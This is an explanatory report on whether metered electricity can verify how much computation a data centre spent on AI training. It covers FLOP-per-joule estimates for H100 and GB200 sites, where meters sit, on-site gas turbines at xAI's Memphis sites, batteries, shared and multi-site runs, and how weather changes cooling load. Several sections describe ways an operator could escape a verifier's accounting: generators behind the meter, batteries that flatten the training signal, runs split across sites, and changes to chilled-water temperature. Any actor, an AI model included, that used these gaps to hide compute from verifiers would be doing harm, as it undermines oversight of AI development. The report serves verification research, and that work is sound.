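# Using metered electricity to verify AI training compute

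## The inference from an electricity meter to a training run

Researchers have proposed several methods for checking how much computation a data centre devotes to training artificial intelligence (AI), including electricity metering. Chips use energy whenever they do arithmetic, so the amount of electricity a building uses gives some indication of how much arithmetic took place inside, and perhaps of whether that arithmetic went into training a large model. How much can be inferred depends on the meter, the cooling system, the chips, the software and the rule that the evidence has to support.

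A data centre houses computers together with the power supply and cooling they need. Data centres for AI hold large numbers of accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and much of the published evidence concerns one model, Nvidia's H100. Eight H100s typically share a server, or node, with ordinary processors, memory and fans. A cluster consists of many nodes connected by a fast network.

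*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes training as starting from a model with random weights, the model's internal numbers. Developers feed data through the model, measure how well it predicts, adjust the weights and repeat. Inference is the later use of the finished model to answer queries. Both consist mostly of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, a person could do each one on a calculator; the difficulty is the number of operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six FLOP per weight per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. By that rule, training Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

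A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. For example, a US executive order for a time required reports on training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The operator runs the data centre whose computing is in question. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival state, that checks the operator's declarations.

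Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that the average American household used 10,791 kWh in 2022. That is an average of 1,232 watts, slightly more than one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips uses.

Only part of the power entering a data centre goes to the computing equipment, and this part is called the IT load. The rest is the site's overhead, chiefly cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy divided by the energy of its IT load, so a site without overhead would have a PUE of exactly 1. Newkirk and colleagues cite 1.1 as the figure that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2023, while Epoch AI uses 1.4 for frontier AI data centres at peak operation. If a verifier has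 only a reading of 140 megawatts (MW) at the site boundary, the IT load would be 100 MW at a PUE of 1.4 and 127 MW at 1.1.

### Why verifiers look at electricity

Most information about what a chip is doing, such as utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and records of memory traffic, comes from the chip itself, which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that a verifier could rely on such readings only with tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring firmware that do not yet exist. A meter on the power feed is physically separate from the chips, so the verifier can own it, seal it, and fit it to an existing data centre without replacing any chips. Undeclared operations also draw current, so an operator cannot keep them off the meter just by leaving them out of a log.

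*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such sensors as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, the operator declares its workloads and the verifier checks the declarations, for example by re-running parts of the workloads on a trusted cluster. The verifier then compares the total declared work with the total computation implied by the power readings. A gap would point to undeclared use.

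This accounting requires a good estimate of how much of its computing capacity a given cluster should be able to use on a given task, and how much power it should draw while doing so. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among open research problems. They also expect that operators will be able to circumvent the sensor layer until research makes substantial progress.

A meter can also serve the more modest purpose of checking a data centre's equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "power accounting", in which an inspector calculates the data centre's expected power draw from the number and type of its chips and compares it with the actual draw. If the two match, the inspector can be more confident that the site holds no undeclared chips. The inspector does not need to estimate how many operations the chips performed.

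### Five premises

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the stronger inference, from energy to operations, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They argue that a verifier who can measure the energy reaching a data centre with reasonable accuracy should be able to convert that figure into a reasonable approximation of the FLOP completed there. They liken this to economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. The comparison is apt, and it also shows a weakness of the method, since a mismatch raises suspicion without identifying its cause. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations and that the conversion to FLOP needs more research.

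Taken apart, the argument from a meter to a violation of a rule on training has five premises.

1. The meter sees all the electricity the site uses. Power that reaches the computers by another route, such as a generator behind the meter, is missing from the total.
2. The verifier can remove the effect of weather. Cooling generally takes more electricity in hot weather, so the reading can rise on a day when the computers did nothing unusual.
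3. The remaining energy limits the number of operations. This holds only as tightly as the verifier knows the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the data and the voltage.
4. The pattern of power use reveals training. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, and the load rises and falls with them.
5. The rule is one that such evidence can test. If a law counts all the FLOP that went into one model, wherever and whenever they ran, no single meter records the quantity in question.

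Different uses of a meter depend on different assumptions. A ceiling on a site's electrical capacity requires little more than a meter that captures all the electricity the site uses. An estimate of total operations also requires the weather correction, unless a submeter isolates the IT load, and its accuracy depends on the figure used for energy per operation. Looking for the regular changes in power use that training produces requires no conversion from joules to FLOP.

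### How much computation, and what kind

The third and fourth premises concern two separate questions: how much computation ran, and what kind it was. Discussions of compute monitoring often conflate them.

Total energy bears on how much computation was done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham address only this question. They add up the power over a period, compare the total with the energy the declared work could have used, and ask how much extra work could fit within that total. From measurements on an older Nvidia chip, they conclude that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addresses what kind of computation was running, using the way power changes from moment to moment. Its result is more encouraging, but it comes from simulated data,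 and the method detects a periodic schedule, which other kinds of load can share.

To show from electricity alone that a training run crossed a compute threshold, a verifier has to establish that the energy was used for training, how much computation was done with it, and that it all belonged to a single run. Total energy use is not enough, because a data centre that spends six weeks answering chatbot queries can use as much energy as one that spends six weeks training a model, and the threshold applies only to training. A clear training rhythm in the power draw is evidence that a run is probably under way, but the verifier still can't tell from it whether the run will end at 10²⁴ FLOP or at 10²⁶.

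### An illustrative site

The IT equipment at a hypothetical site draws 100 MW. Each accelerator accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of that load, including its share of the servers, switches and other equipment around it, so the site has about 71,000 accelerators. Each achieves an average of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second over a training run.

Dividing 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second by 1,400 joules per second gives about 2.9×10¹¹ FLOP per joule. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 3.5×10¹⁴ joules, or about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh), roughly what 9,000 American households use in a year. At 100 MW, the whole site would use that much in 40 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of the most powerful systems in 2024 according to Wasil and colleagues, would take 4 days on the whole site, or 40 days on a tenth of it, using 10 of the 100 MW.

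This count includes only the FLOP that the mathematics of training requires. Chips also execute other operations, such as recalculating an intermediate result instead of storing it, and these use energy too. Kimpson and colleagues therefore count executed operations in their work on hidden compute. The site's rate of 4×10¹⁴ measures useful work, so it already excludes these extra operations.

### Checking the assumptions

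The assumed speed is realistic for the H100. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the chip's peak as 1.4×10¹² FLOP per second per watt in a 16-bit number format, or 9.8×10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 700 watts, so the site runs at 41% of peak. Patel and Nishball report the same percentage for Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s.

However, utilisation also depends on software. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark, which trained the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3 on 128 H100s, utilisation rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone. If power per accelerator stayed at 1.4 kW, the illustrative site would take 48 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 34% utilisation and 30 days at 54%.

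The assumed power is on the high side. It comes from Epoch AI's method for estimating cluster power, which multiplies the chip's 700-watt rating by 1.64 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, giving 1.4 kW. Epoch then applies a discount factor of 0.85, which lowers the estimate to 1.2 kW.

Measurements support the lower end of the range. Newkirk and colleagues combined readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data and found that 8-GPU H100 nodes training GPT-3 drew 7.67 kW on average, or 0.96 kW per GPU. The manufacturer rates the node at 10.2 kW, and none of their workloads averaged more than 76% of that. A whole site also powers equipment outside the nodes, so 0.96 kW per GPU is probably too low for a site, but 1.2 kW looks more accurate than 1.4 kW. At 1.2 kW, the same 100 MW would power about 83,000 accelerators and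 reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 35 days. The illustrative site therefore tends to understate computation per joule, which is the wrong direction for a verifier who wants an upper limit.

The gap between rated and actual power also causes trouble in grid planning. Newkirk and colleagues quote a grid planner who asked of a facility billed as 100 MW, "how much demand is that really?" For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, they estimate 49 GWh from their measurement-based model and 68 GWh from the ratings. Even excluding overhead, the difference represents more than 10²⁵ FLOP at the illustrative site's rate, so a verifier who used the ratings could be wrong by an entire threshold.

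Energy per token provides a check on the whole conversion. For training in a 16-bit format, Patel and Nishball put Llama 3 405B at 8.8 joules per token and GPT-3 at 3.63. An 8-bit format lowers the GPT-3 figure to 2.46. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity, and a separate Epoch AI page puts its training compute at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The six-FLOP rule converts the joules per token into the figures below.

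| Basis | FLOP per joule | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative site, 1.4 kW per accelerator | 2.9×10¹¹ | 97 GWh |
| The same site, 1.2 kW per accelerator | 3.3×10¹¹ | 83 GWh |
| Llama 3 405B, 16-bit | 2.8×10¹¹ | 101 GWh |
| GPT-3, 16-bit | 2.9×10¹¹ | 96 GWh |
| GPT-3, 8-bit | 4.3×10¹¹ | 65 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 4.5×10¹¹ | 62 GWh |

The close match in the 16-bit rows is partly luck. Patel and Nishball's clusters ran at about 54% of peak, well above the site's 41%, and their energy figures include typical data-centre overhead, while the site's do not. With a PUE of 1.3, say, removing that overhead would raise their Llama figure to 3.6×10¹¹ FLOP per joule of IT load. They also estimated the cluster's power draw instead of metering it. The Grok 4 row is weaker evidence still, because both inputs are estimates that rest on assumptions about how xAI scaled up from an earlier model. The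 rows do support an order-of-magnitude estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes somewhere between 60 and 100 GWh.

Newer chips do more computation per joule, which changes the conversion further. SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel and Nishball write for, puts the GB200's 16-bit peak at 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 153% above the H100's. The GB200 draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. If the power used by surrounding equipment grows in proportion and utilisation stays the same, a site of GB200s achieves about 4.2×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and 10²⁶ FLOP takes 67 GWh, or 28 days at 100 MW. Constellation Research reported Nvidia's claim that its benchmarks showed 2.6 times the training performance per GPU, which implies a gain per joule similar to the one calculated from SemiAnalysis's figures.

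Power ratings don't predict the actual draw of these newer chips any more reliably. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that a B300, a later chip of the same generation, drew 36–53% of its 1,100-watt rating on some image-processing tasks and 95–97% on another.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would cut the electricity needed for 10²⁶ FLOP from 97 GWh to about 50 GWh within two years. A fixed allowance of electricity would therefore allow more computation every year. The same page reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre is doubling every ten months, and Epoch AI had already estimated that the largest training runs used more than 100 MW. At a site ten times the size of the illustrative one, with the same chips, 10²⁶ FLOP takes four days.

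## What the meter sees and what it misses

The first premise, that the meter records all the electricity a site uses, depends on where the meter is. A meter measures the power passing through one point in the wiring, so its reading is the total for everything supplied through that point.

### From the grid connection to the chips

interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study by a European think tank, traces the path of the electricity. High-voltage power arrives at the site boundary and passes through transformers and switchgear, which lower the voltage and divide the supply into circuits. Next come uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), battery units that smooth out disturbances and keep the computers running when the grid fails. Distribution units then share the power among the servers in each rack, the tall cabinet that holds them. Finally, power supplies inside the rack convert it to the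 low-voltage direct current that chips use.

Each stage loses some energy as heat. interface puts these losses at 8–11% of total power in conventional data centres and expects them to be higher in AI clusters, whose racks carry much more current. It estimates that servers take 55–65% of a frontier AI cluster's power at peak operation, with the GPUs alone taking about 40%. Switches and other IT equipment outside the servers use about 14% as much power as the servers do. At a site that draws 100 MW from the grid, the IT load would then be 63–74 MW, of which about 40 MW reaches the GPUs.

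A verifier can't safely apply these shares to an unfamiliar site. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a 10 MW facility. An earlier estimate attributed 60% of the facility's energy to computing and 30% to cooling, but in a simulation of peak operation the server room took 85% of the power and cooling took 15%. ARI's policy brief *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* notes that utilities can track a facility's total load but can't tell how much of it goes to computing and how much to cooling, so they can't supply the right split either.

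### Three places for a meter

The table compares the utility's billing meter with two meters closer to the chips. The intervals and owners are typical and differ between sites.

| | Billing meter at the grid connection | Submeter on the IT feed | Meter at the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes | Everything the site draws from the grid | Servers, storage and switches, with any losses downstream | One rack's servers, with their fans and power supplies |
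| Leaves out | On-site generation | Cooling plant and losses upstream | Cooling plant and all other racks |
| Typical interval | 15 minutes to an hour | Seconds to minutes | Seconds |
| Typical error | Well under 1% | Varies with the product | Varies with the product |
| Usual owner | Utility | Operator | Operator |

Even a rack meter doesn't isolate computation, because server fans and power supplies also draw current through it. A submeter counts UPS losses and battery charging as IT load unless it is downstream of the UPS. Placing a submeter on the IT feed removes most of the effect of weather on the reading.

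How often a meter takes readings can largely be chosen separately from where it is installed. In their work on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues expect a retrofitted meter to be installed at either the rack or the facility input and to take about ten readings a second. A billing meter's 15-minute totals are adequate for adding up energy but can't show a cycle that lasts about a second.

Over several weeks, random errors in the readings average out and have little effect on the total, but calibration errors persist. A meter that reads 0.5% low throughout a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the illustrative site would miss about 0.5 GWh, or 5×10²³ FLOP. That is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation and power per chip. However, tests of hidden compute have not yet used this kind of meter. Kimpson and colleagues instead read energy from sensors on the chip in their experiments and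 allowed a tolerance of 5%, taken from documentation for much older Nvidia chips. They list retrofitting a meter to the power feed as a next step, but warn that it would have its own calibration error and would also measure conversion losses and cooling.

Who owns the meter affects how far a verifier can trust its reading. A utility seals its billing meter and loses money if the meter reads low, so it has reason to keep the reading accurate. This helps a domestic regulator, but it helps a rival state less if the government under inspection owns the utility. Operators install submeters and rack meters for their own purposes, such as planning capacity, and readings from them amount to another declaration by the operator.

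The verifier can avoid this problem by installing its own tamper-evident meter. Kimpson and colleagues mention clamping it around an existing input cable as one option. The seal would have to cover the current sensors as well as the case, and an inspector would still need to trace the wiring to confirm that no other cable bypasses the meter.

That inspection becomes laborious if done rack by rack. According to interface, AI racks range from 30 to 120 kW, so an IT load of 100 MW fills roughly 800 to 3,300 of them. Submetering the main IT feeds takes far fewer instruments. A verifier could then meter a sample of racks and compare the readings with the operator's figures for the same racks.

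### Electricity from the site's own generators

Dhakal and colleagues define a data centre's demand as what it uses before any on-site generation or storage. To get what passes through the grid connection, one has to add those as separate terms with the right signs:

grid reading = site demand − on-site generation − battery discharge + battery charging

If a site draws 100 MW from the grid and 50 MW from its own gas turbines, the grid meter records only two thirds of its 150 MW demand. At a PUE of 1.25, the IT load is 120 MW, but a verifier who used only the grid reading would calculate 80 MW. Over 40 days, at the illustrative site's rate of computation per joule, 120 MW yields 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP and 80 MW yields 7.9×10²⁵. The verifier would wrongly conclude that the run stayed below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

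The missing share can also change without affecting the grid meter's reading. If the turbines' output rose to 100 MW to power additional chips, the grid meter would still read 100 MW, which would then be only half of the site's use.

A sealed meter on each generator's output would close the gap, as would a submeter on the IT feed downstream of the point where all the supplies join. Fuel records offer a rougher check. Over 40 days, the 50 MW of turbines generate 48 GWh, which takes about 137 GWh of gas at an assumed efficiency of 35%. A verifier who had the gas bill but knew only that the efficiency was between 30% and 40% would infer 41–55 GWh of electricity. The gas supplier keeps its records independently of the operator, but solar panels and wind turbines have no fuel records to check.

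The problem exists in practice at xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In August 2024, *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) asked the Shelby County Health Department to investigate four 16 MW gas turbines and several smaller ones at the company's first site, Colossus. *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from SELC, an environmental law group opposed to the project, says the site opened in June 2024 and xAI installed 35 turbines without permits. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) also reports that as many as 35 had been running. On 2 July 2025 the county approved a permit for 15. SACE, a clean-energy advocacy group, put the combined capacity of those 15 at nearly 250 MW.

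According to ARI, Colossus draws 150 MW from the grid. If all 15 permitted turbines also ran at full power, the grid meter would record only 38% of the site's total supply. How much the turbines run is unclear. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, describes them as secondary emergency backup, while SACE objected that the permit would let them run around the clock all year. xAI told the television station WREG that it had decommissioned the temporary turbines and was running only those the permit allows. The permit limits capacity, but only a generator meter would show how much of that capacity the site used.

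Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that xAI's second large site, Colossus 2, has its data centre in Memphis and its main power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the plant, which had a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Stanciuc (2026) gives a lower count, based on regulators' emails, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. By either count, xAI had acknowledged no more than about half of the turbines.

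*Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026, but that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility, announced its grid connection only towards the end of the year. Until then, a TVA meter would probably have recorded little or nothing. Elon Musk of SpaceX said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, a figure TVA did not confirm. Mississippi has also permitted 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, so the grid meter may still record only part of the site's electricity use.

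Air permits and inspections help a verifier find generators, but official records can lag well behind what is installed. According to ARI, flyovers commissioned by civil-society groups revealed unpermitted turbines at the first Memphis site. A verifier would need access to records on both sides of the state line and a way to check them against aerial photographs or a site visit.

On-site generation alone is not a sign of evasion. TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* attributes it mainly to slow grid connections, which can take about seven years for a 100 MW facility in Northern Virginia. It reports that OpenAI adopted gas turbines at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025.

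### Batteries and power smoothing

A battery consumes little energy overall, but it lets a site draw electricity at one time and run its computers on it at another. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, container-sized battery units, at xAI's Memphis hub. If each stores about 4 megawatt-hours, they hold 2.9 GWh, enough to supply 1.2 GW for about 2.4 hours.

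A site drawing 1.2 GW uses about 1,150 GWh over 40 days. The battery could lower the metered total by at most 0.25%, by starting full and ending empty. Its losses could raise the total by about 1%, assuming 10% is lost per full cycle and the battery cycles once a day, so a verifier who ignored them would overestimate the computing. The battery could distort an hourly reading much more, because it could in principle supply much of the load for that long.

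Batteries can also remove the fast changes in power that might identify training. Haggi and Morankar (2026), in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, propose placing batteries between the computers and the gas turbines because sudden swings in load can fatigue a turbine's shaft or trip it offline. Dhakal and colleagues note that UPS batteries, in-rack storage, chip power limits and workload scheduling can also reduce swings. A smooth reading is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something.

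Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase any pattern at the meter, but they do not model that case. The verifier could recover the pattern by moving the meter to the computers' side of the battery, or by adding a second meter to record the battery's charge and discharge, if it were as fast as the main meter and synchronised with it. To check only total energy, the verifier needs to know just the battery's charge at the start and end of the period and its losses in between. Storage built into the racks is harder to handle because it can sit behind even a rack meter, so the verifier would have to inspect the equipment itself.

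### Shared sites and distributed runs

Even a meter that records all the electricity a site uses can't show whose computation used it. Suppose ten companies each rent a tenth of the illustrative site and each trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP over 40 days. The IT load uses 97 GWh, the same as if one company had used the whole site for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, only the single run would be a violation.

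Where each tenant has its own racks, a submeter on each tenant's feed, together with the leases, would distinguish the two cases. Cloud providers rent the same chips to different customers at different times, so the verifier would also need the provider's log of who used which chips and when. Rack meters could then show whether chips listed as idle were drawing power as if they were busy, but not whether the log names the right customer.

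The opposite problem arises when one run uses several sites. Four sites with IT loads of 25 MW each could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days, while the meter at each recorded only 24 GWh of computing. A verifier who knows that the sites worked on the same model can easily add up the readings, but electricity totals don't show whether they did. SpaceX's cluster in the Memphis area, for example, comprises three data centres, with two more in development, according to Skidmore, who also reports that Musk claims more than 1 GW of IT capacity for it. It is unclear how much of that equipment has power. Meters at the individual buildings could show this, but not whether the buildings share a training run.

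To verify a training run spread across several sites, the verifier would need the operator to declare which sites took part, as well as records of the data that passed between them. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose could supply such records if they covered the links between sites. The meters should also share a common clock, so that the verifier can compare activity at different sites over the same period. The verifier would also need access to every site. If part of a run takes place in a country that has not agreed to inspections, the meters elsewhere will record only the energy used at their own sites.

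## How outdoor temperature changes a data centre's power use

Even a meter that captures every source of supply combines computing and cooling in one reading, and the electricity used for cooling changes with the weather. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the illustrative site's IT load of 100 MW produces about 100 MW of heat, which the cooling system has to remove all year. Outdoor temperature has little effect on the amount of heat and mainly affects how much electricity the cooling system uses to move it outdoors.

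### The path of the heat

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) divides a typical cooling system into three loops. In the first, fans or pumps move air or liquid through the racks, where it picks up heat from the chips. In the second, cold water takes up that heat in a heat exchanger and carries it to a chiller. The third loop carries the heat from the chiller to a cooling tower or similar equipment outside, which releases it into the air.

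The chiller works like a refrigerator. A refrigerant absorbs heat from the water as it evaporates on the cold side. An electric compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure and temperature, so that it condenses on the hot side and gives up the heat. To do this, the refrigerant has to be warmer than whatever carries the heat away. On a hot day the compressor therefore has to raise its temperature further, which takes more electricity for each joule of heat removed.

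A cooling system's coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it removes per unit of electricity it uses. For a chiller with its cold side at temperature T_c and its hot side at T_h, both in kelvin, thermodynamics limits the COP to at most T_c / (T_h − T_c). With the cold side at 5 °C, the limit is about 14 when the hot side is at 25 °C and about 7 when it is at 45 °C. Real chillers have COPs well below these limits, but their COPs also fall as the weather gets hotter.

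*A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (Rahmani, Moser and Seyedmahmoudian, 2018) reproduces efficiency figures for a chiller plant at outdoor temperatures from 0 to 41 °C. The last column below applies them to the illustrative site's 100 MW of heat.

| Outdoor temperature | COP of the chiller plant | Electricity to remove 100 MW of heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 5.82 | 17.2 MW |
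| 10 °C | 5.13 | 19.5 MW |
| 20 °C | 4.34 | 23.0 MW |
| 30 °C | 3.52 | 28.4 MW |
| 41 °C | 2.66 | 37.6 MW |

The COP falls by a fairly steady 0.07 to 0.08 per degree of warming, but electricity use depends on 1/COP, so it rises more steeply as the temperature increases. An extra degree adds about 0.2 MW just above freezing and about 0.9 MW above 35 °C. A verifier who measured a site's response to temperature in spring and extended it as a straight line would underestimate the electricity used for cooling in a heatwave.

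Chiller power also depends on the temperature of the chilled water. Rahmani and colleagues cite a drop of about 15% in chiller power at peak load when the operator supplies water at 12.8 °C instead of 7.2 °C. An operator can therefore change the meter reading by adjusting the water temperature, even if the weather and the computing stay the same.

### An equation for the whole site

A simple equation relates the site's total power to its IT load:

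P = L + IT × (1 + 1/COP)

Here P is the total power, L is the fixed losses (mainly in electrical equipment), and IT is the IT load. The electricity for cooling is IT/COP. The COP covers the whole cooling system, including fans and pumps, so it differs from the COP of a chiller alone.

At the illustrative site, L is 8 MW, and the COP is 8 in cool weather and 4 in hot weather. The table also shows a more efficient site with the same IT load and fixed losses.

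| | Illustrative site, cool | Illustrative site, hot | Efficient site, cool | Efficient site, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| COP | 8 | 4 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Cooling | 12.5 MW | 25 MW | 4 MW | 8 MW |
| Total | 120.5 MW | 133 MW | 112 MW | 116 MW |
| PUE | 1.205 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.16 |

Hot weather adds 12.5 MW, or 10%, to the illustrative site's reading, even if the computing workload stays the same. In cool weather, each megawatt of IT load draws 1.125 MW in total, so the operator would have to add about 11 MW of computing equipment to cause the same rise. That is about 7,900 accelerators, which could perform 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days. Without a weather correction, a 40-day hot spell could look like an undeclared training run on the scale of those that produced the most powerful systems of 2024.

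The opposite error is possible in autumn. As the need for cooling falls, the operator could bring those 11 MW of equipment into use while the meter stayed at 133 MW. An operator might do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, point out that a site with a fixed power limit has less electricity left for computing in summer. Operators commonly install only as many servers as they can run on the hottest days. An operator who installed more would have to slow some of them down in summer, and the site's total power use could stay nearly constant all year while its IT load changed with the seasons.

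The COP halves at both sites, but the efficient site's reading rises by only 4 MW, or 3.6%. The rise equals the IT load multiplied by the change in 1/COP. A fall in COP from 8 to 4 adds 0.125 MW per megawatt of IT load, while a fall from 25 to 12.5 adds 0.04 MW.

The equation ignores the heat from electrical losses and any change in the size of those losses. If the cooling system had to remove all 8 MW of that heat, it would use an extra 1 MW in cool weather and 2 MW in hot weather. Some losses also grow with the IT load, and Haggi and Morankar's load model includes higher transformer losses at high outdoor temperatures. These corrections are probably small compared with the 12.5 MW that the change in COP adds.

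### Dry heat and humid heat

The way a site releases its heat determines which outdoor temperature affects its COP. A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes that carry warm fluid, so its performance depends on the dry-bulb temperature, which an ordinary thermometer measures. A cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. The tower can cool the remaining water to slightly above the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that air reaches when water evaporates into it.

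The wet-bulb temperature is about 23 °C on a desert afternoon at 40 °C and 20% relative humidity, and about 28 °C on a humid afternoon at 33 °C and 70%. Dry coolers depend on air temperature, so a site that uses them needs more electricity on the desert afternoon. A site with cooling towers needs more on the humid afternoon, because the towers depend on wet-bulb temperature. A weather correction based on air temperature alone would therefore adjust the cooling-tower site's electricity use in the wrong direction.

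Rahmani and colleagues conclude that humidity has a negligible effect, but they consider only how it changes air's ability to conduct heat. Humidity also strongly affects evaporation in cooling towers. Badakhshan, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors*, model the chiller's compressor power as a function of outdoor temperature and relative humidity.

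Evaporative cooling can save a lot of electricity on hot days. Ren and colleagues estimate that it cuts the highest hourly PUE by roughly 10% to 30% compared with dry cooling. They cite a technology company that reported a reduction from 1.35 to 1.10 in a Central European climate. At a site with an IT load of 100 MW, that would cut total power from 135 to 110 MW. A 30% cut is possible only where dry cooling performs poorly, with a PUE of at least 1.43, because PUE can't go below 1.

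They also propose that operators turn evaporative cooling on and off according to local water supplies. The electricity meter there could then give quite different readings at the same temperature and humidity. A verifier would need to know when the evaporative cooling was on, which a water meter could show.

### Cooling without compressors

In cool weather, many sites can turn off their compressors and use an economiser, which cools with outside air or water. Some economisers blow filtered outside air into the server hall, while others use cold water from the cooling tower to cool the second loop directly. With the compressors off, the cooling system uses electricity only for fans and pumps.

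At a site with an economiser, cooling power changes little from day to day while the outside air is cold enough to provide all the cooling. As the weather warms, compressors provide some of the cooling and eventually all of it. Haggi and Morankar represent this by multiplying chiller power by one of four values, depending on which of three temperature thresholds the weather has passed. Real controls can change over more gradually, but a straight line would still be a poor fit for power against temperature at a site whose compressors are off for half the year.

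Liquid cooling can make chillers unnecessary in much warmer weather, because water removes heat so effectively that it can be quite warm when it reaches the chips. Masanet gives the example of a system that supplies water at 45 °C. As a rule of thumb, a dry cooler can bring water to within 5 °C of the outside air, so this system needs no chiller until the air is hotter than 40 °C. Few places get that hot for more than a small part of the year.

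The dry cooler's fans still use more electricity in warmer weather. As the outside air gets closer to the temperature of the water, each cubic metre removes less heat, so the fans have to move more air. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the airflow can take up to eight times as much electricity.

Masanet describes a common arrangement in which liquid cools a rack's processors and air cools everything else. A chiller may have to cool that air even when the liquid loop doesn't need one. At the efficient site, for example, dry coolers could remove 80 MW of heat, using 1.5 MW in cool weather and 3 MW in hot weather. Chillers could remove the other 20 MW with a COP of 8 in cool weather and 4 in hot weather, using 2.5 MW and 5 MW. Cooling would then take 4 MW in cool weather and 8 MW in hot weather, as in the table.

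*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compares warm-water and chilled-water systems in a simulation of a site in Tampa, Florida. The warm-water system had the higher PUE in 785 hours of the year, or 9%. In all of those hours, the weather was cool and dry and the IT load was at 25% of capacity, the simulation's minimum. The chilled-water plant's chiller was at its most efficient in that weather, while the warm-water plant relied on a less efficient chiller for the heat left in the room. The warm-water system's PUE was never more than 0.023 higher, but the result shows that the effect of weather depends partly on the IT load.

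### Delays and steps

Cooling power lags behind changes in computing because the heat first has to warm the air, water and pipes. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that cooling power doesn't react for 90 seconds, and that air-handling equipment then makes 63% of its adjustment within 60 seconds and chillers within 120 seconds. On these figures, chillers complete 95% of their adjustment about seven and a half minutes after the change in computing.

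Such a delay hardly affects hourly or daily totals, but it filters out fast changes. If the IT load rises and falls once a second, as it can during training, the percentage variation in air-handling power in this model is less than 0.3% of the percentage variation in the IT load. Cooling therefore adds an almost steady load, and the meter can still record the swings from the computers.

Thermal storage can produce much longer delays. Dhakal and colleagues note that it can separate part of the cooling demand from short-term changes in IT load. For example, an operator who chills a tank of water overnight and uses it the next afternoon moves some electricity use to the coolest hours. An hourly comparison of power and temperature would then be misleading, and a daily one less so.

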